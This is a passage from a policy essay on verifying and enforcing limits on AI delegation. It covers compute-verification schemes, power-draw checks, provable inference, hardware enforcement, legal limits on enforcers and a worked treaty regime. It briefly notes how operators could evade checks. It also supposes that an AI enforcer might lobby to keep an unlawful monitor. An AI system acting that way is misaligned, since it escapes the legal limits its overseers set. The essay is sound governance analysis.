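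Arms inspectors have made credible checks a few times despite limits on what they could examine. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and international inspectors eventually accepted a compromise that let them account for the uranium without fully seeing the machines.

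Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's civilian uses affect such agreements. Daley borrows their contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Everyday delegation to AI is more like the fermenter. An inspector checking whether an insurer's staff really decide claims will probably also see customers' medical records and how the insurer sets its prices.

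### Sealed records

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, contains the most developed proposal for reducing what an enforcer learns. The proposal relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

1. Devices on a data centre's cables compute hashes of the traffic and send only those to the inspector.
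2. The owner keeps the data itself.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The owner feeds that data into a guarded, disconnected computer in the same facility, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the work.
5. The computer releases one answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the job used an approved model.

Sampling makes monitoring affordable. If one job in 1,000 broke the rules, a random sample of about 3,000 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

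False alarms are a serious problem because a mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone cheated, the software was faulty or a cosmic ray changed one bit. If one honest job in 100,000 failed the check, an inspector who sampled 10,000 jobs a day would get a false alarm every ten days on average. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on steps for investigating a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice.

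Several research groups are working on parts of such a system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to hash all the traffic when neither side trusts the other's chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to record a model's state at intervals between its layers, so that a checker can repeat only a small part of a computation.

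A simpler check would measure the electricity that chips use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families. It also tests a stricter check, which learns from a reference recording of the declared work and flags anything that looks different. But if an operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making that recording, the check would treat training as normal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

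Cankaya's hardest case is an approved model being used for forbidden work, as happens in most unsanctioned automation. The system stores the model's inputs and outputs, so the guarded computer could search them for requests to choose which drivers to dismiss. But those records wouldn't show whether a manager had thought about the model's answer.

### Proofs and chips that enforce rules

A cryptographic proof can convince an inspector that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the secret data behind it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply.

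The test model was a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Making a proof took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Proving every reply would therefore take far too much chip time, but proving a random one in 1,000 would add only about 7%.

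A provider couldn't simply switch this on. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. When researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary inference, none matched that version's preferred words throughout. The code is also an unmaintained research project. In policing limits on delegation, a proof could show that a firm used the model it had declared, but not who made the decision.

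Hardware could also enforce rules directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor the chip and could stop work that broke agreed rules, so the owner's data would never have to leave the building. But the rules could be updated, and whoever could approve an update would have enormous power. A proposed US–Chinese deal called Plan A would eventually let either country halt the other's chips. That would reassure two rivals who distrust each other, but it would also let either government shut down useful services during an unrelated quarrel.

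David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that none of these tools is ready to police a treaty. He thinks a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. He says he is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for research, but specialists, Baker and colleagues, reached a similar view in 2025. They judged that violators could probably get around the devices until research made substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews needed little preparation.

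An enforcer of everyday limits could already make modest use of ordinary hashes. The courier company could send the enforcer a hash of each day's decision log and keep the log. An inspector who later obtained the log with a warrant could check it against the hash to see whether the company had changed it. This check wouldn't reveal false information that the company had originally entered.

### Legal limits under pressure

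Technology can limit what the enforcer sees, but laws and institutions have to limit what it does. Their record is mixed.

Restricting information to a narrow purpose is a weak safeguard if legislators can change the purpose, so information is much safer if the enforcer never collects it. The US Census Bureau promised to keep answers to the 1940 census confidential. Congress suspended that protection in March 1942, and the next year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

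Warrants work badly when the judge hears only one side. The secret US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. It made the government change others, so counting rejections understates its influence. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. When an AI enforcer applies for a warrant, the judge should also hear from a lawyer whose job is to oppose the application.

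Expiry dates can work, though slowly. The government used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress had originally set the section to expire at the end of 2005, but renewed it several times before letting it lapse in March 2020, when Congress and President Trump couldn't agree on another extension.

Splitting authority prevents one faction from taking over but can also stop enforcement. No party may hold more than three of the six seats on the US Federal Election Commission, and most decisions need four votes. For most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, the commission had fewer than four members, so it couldn't penalise anyone.

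Independent inspectors need protection from those they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Inspectors of private companies face a different pressure, because the companies often pay them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI evaluators sign contracts with the developers whose products they evaluate. California passed laws in September setting standards for evaluators and creating a public registry of them, but a registry doesn't change who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in an experiment in the Indian state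 of Gujarat. Researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sometimes rechecked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

Published statistics can survive political pressure even if the statistician suffers. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistics agency from 2010 to 2015, reported a larger budget deficit than earlier officials had admitted. The EU's statistics office accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years and a court convicted him of breach of duty.

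Europol, the EU's police agency, shows how hard it is to hold enforcers to the same rules as everyone else. In January 2022, the EU's data protection supervisor ordered it to delete old data on people with no established link to crime. By June, EU lawmakers had changed the rules so that Europol could keep much of it. An AI enforcer told to stop using an unlawful monitor might also seek a change in the law so that it could keep using it.

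The right of appeal has held up best, at least at the United Nations. The Security Council used to freeze the assets of suspected al-Qaeda supporters without a hearing. In 2008 the CJEU annulled the EU's measures against Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The following year the council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee objects or the council takes up the case. The council probably accepted these limits because European courts could refuse to apply its list, which is leverage that domestic watchdogs seldom have.

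### Limits that need few inspectors

Some measures avoid the need for a powerful enforcer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make this one of their tests and reject any new regulator that others could easily misuse. They favour disclosure, recommending that Congress require AI developers to report incidents and explain how they manage risk, and that companies voluntarily publish more of their research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

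These proposals concern AI research, but a government could also make firms publish which decisions they leave to software. Publication might restrain a bank that worries about its customers' reaction or a minister facing an election. It would do little to restrain a little-known company, and a hesitant firm might decide to automate after seeing a long public list of rivals that already have.

Liability lets the people affected enforce the rules themselves. Under a 2008 Illinois law, individuals can sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In another, the face-recognition company Clearview AI agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2024, the legislature reduced the possible damages after a court counted every scan as a separate violation. Liability works well for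 wrongful dismissal, where an obvious victim has something to gain by suing. It can't prevent a gradual loss of political influence, because no single person can prove how much one company's automation reduced their influence.

A right to a human decision also takes fairly little staff time to provide. Suppose the courier company closes 10,000 accounts a year, one driver in ten asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. However, the other 9,000 decisions would remain automatic, and the reviews might be a formality. Several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud won in an Amsterdam appeals court in 2023, but only because they knew enough to sue. The court found that human involvement in their dismissals had been little more than symbolic.

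Taxes would discourage automation without forbidding it. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% but equipment and software at only about 5% after its recent tax cuts. Narrowing that gap would weaken the incentive to replace staff without requiring new inspectors. A tax on AI use is less promising for important decisions. Reading a 5,000-token dismissal file with a model that charges $0.10 per million tokens costs a twentieth of a cent, so even a 1,000% tax would add only half a cent. A state that depended on automation taxes would also have less need to listen to its workers, and would start to resemble the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

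Governments could instead reserve certain jobs for people. French law has long barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing. Legislatures could extend this approach to prosecutors, military commanders and officials who draft laws. These jobs matter most for preventing a seizure of power, and few enough people hold them for courts and parliaments to question those people directly. A parliamentary committee could require the official who signed a regulation to explain it without AI assistance. This would make it harder for a ministry to sign a regulation that nobody had worked through, but it wouldn't stop a government with a docile parliament, or affect private firms.

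### A worked regime

Suppose ten countries agree that, for five years, people will stay in charge of a short list of decisions: hiring and firing, refusing credit, insurance or public benefits, drafting laws, and using armed force. The agreement does not limit the use of AI for refunds, translation or most other purposes. The countries enforce it as follows.

1. Suppliers of software for the listed decisions report each business client and how many people the software scored, but send no personal records. AI providers keep business logs for 12 months and open them only under a warrant that names the firm.
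2. A public lottery selects 8% of firms with at least 500 employees for an audit each year. In the United States that would mean about 1,600 audits, costing $32 million at the earlier price of $20,000 each. Inspectors plant faulty recommendations to see whether managers catch them.
3. Anyone affected by a listed decision receives a notice, can demand that a person decide, and can sue.
4. Smaller firms face questions only after a complaint or a mismatch with a supplier's report. Nobody monitors households.
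5. A parliamentary committee chaired by the opposition questions ministries and armed forces. The enforcer's own AI may suggest cases but can't accuse anybody.

Chip registration would add little to this agreement, although it needn't be oppressive. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it to American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14. The comparison is fair for chips, but it also shows a risk for delegation, because pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search. To avoid this risk, suppliers in the example report totals instead of individual cases.

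The listed decisions would probably make up well under a tenth of all AI delegation. Nobody has measured how they are divided between governments and firms, so the figures below are guesses to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Who delegates listed decisions | Units without an agreement | Units within reach | Units stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and armies | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Firms with at least 500 employees | 45 | 45 | 30 |
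| Smaller firms | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Households | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 51 |

The agreement would reach about 80% of this delegation and stop about half. Much of the delegation that continued would come from small firms running free models on their own computers, large firms whose managers approve whatever the software recommends, and secretive parts of government. In the toy example, compliant firms were better off with the agreement only while fewer than half of all firms cheated, and the 49 remaining units would be barely below that threshold. This count overstates the problem in one way, because it gives a ministry's decision no more weight than a shop's. But small couriers could still undercut large ones, which might then stop complying. The countries would need to lower the size limit in industries where that happened.

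Random audits would give the best early warning of failure, because the share of violators they find doesn't depend on whom inspectors suspect. A rise in that share in a single industry would matter even if the national figure stayed flat. It would also be a bad sign if managers missed most of the planted errors. Officials should also count firms with just under 500 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin.

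Abuse would show in the choice of targets. If newspapers made up 0.1% of large firms, 400 investigations outside the lottery should include about 0.4 newspapers. Chance would almost never produce eight, though there might be an innocent reason, such as a scoring product popular with publishers. Other warning signs would be requests from the police or tax office to use the logs, and judges who never refused a warrant.

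The enforcer might hide these signs by publishing its figures late. The agreement could therefore suspend the enforcer's power to seek new warrants whenever the figures were three months overdue, until the parliament voted to restore it.
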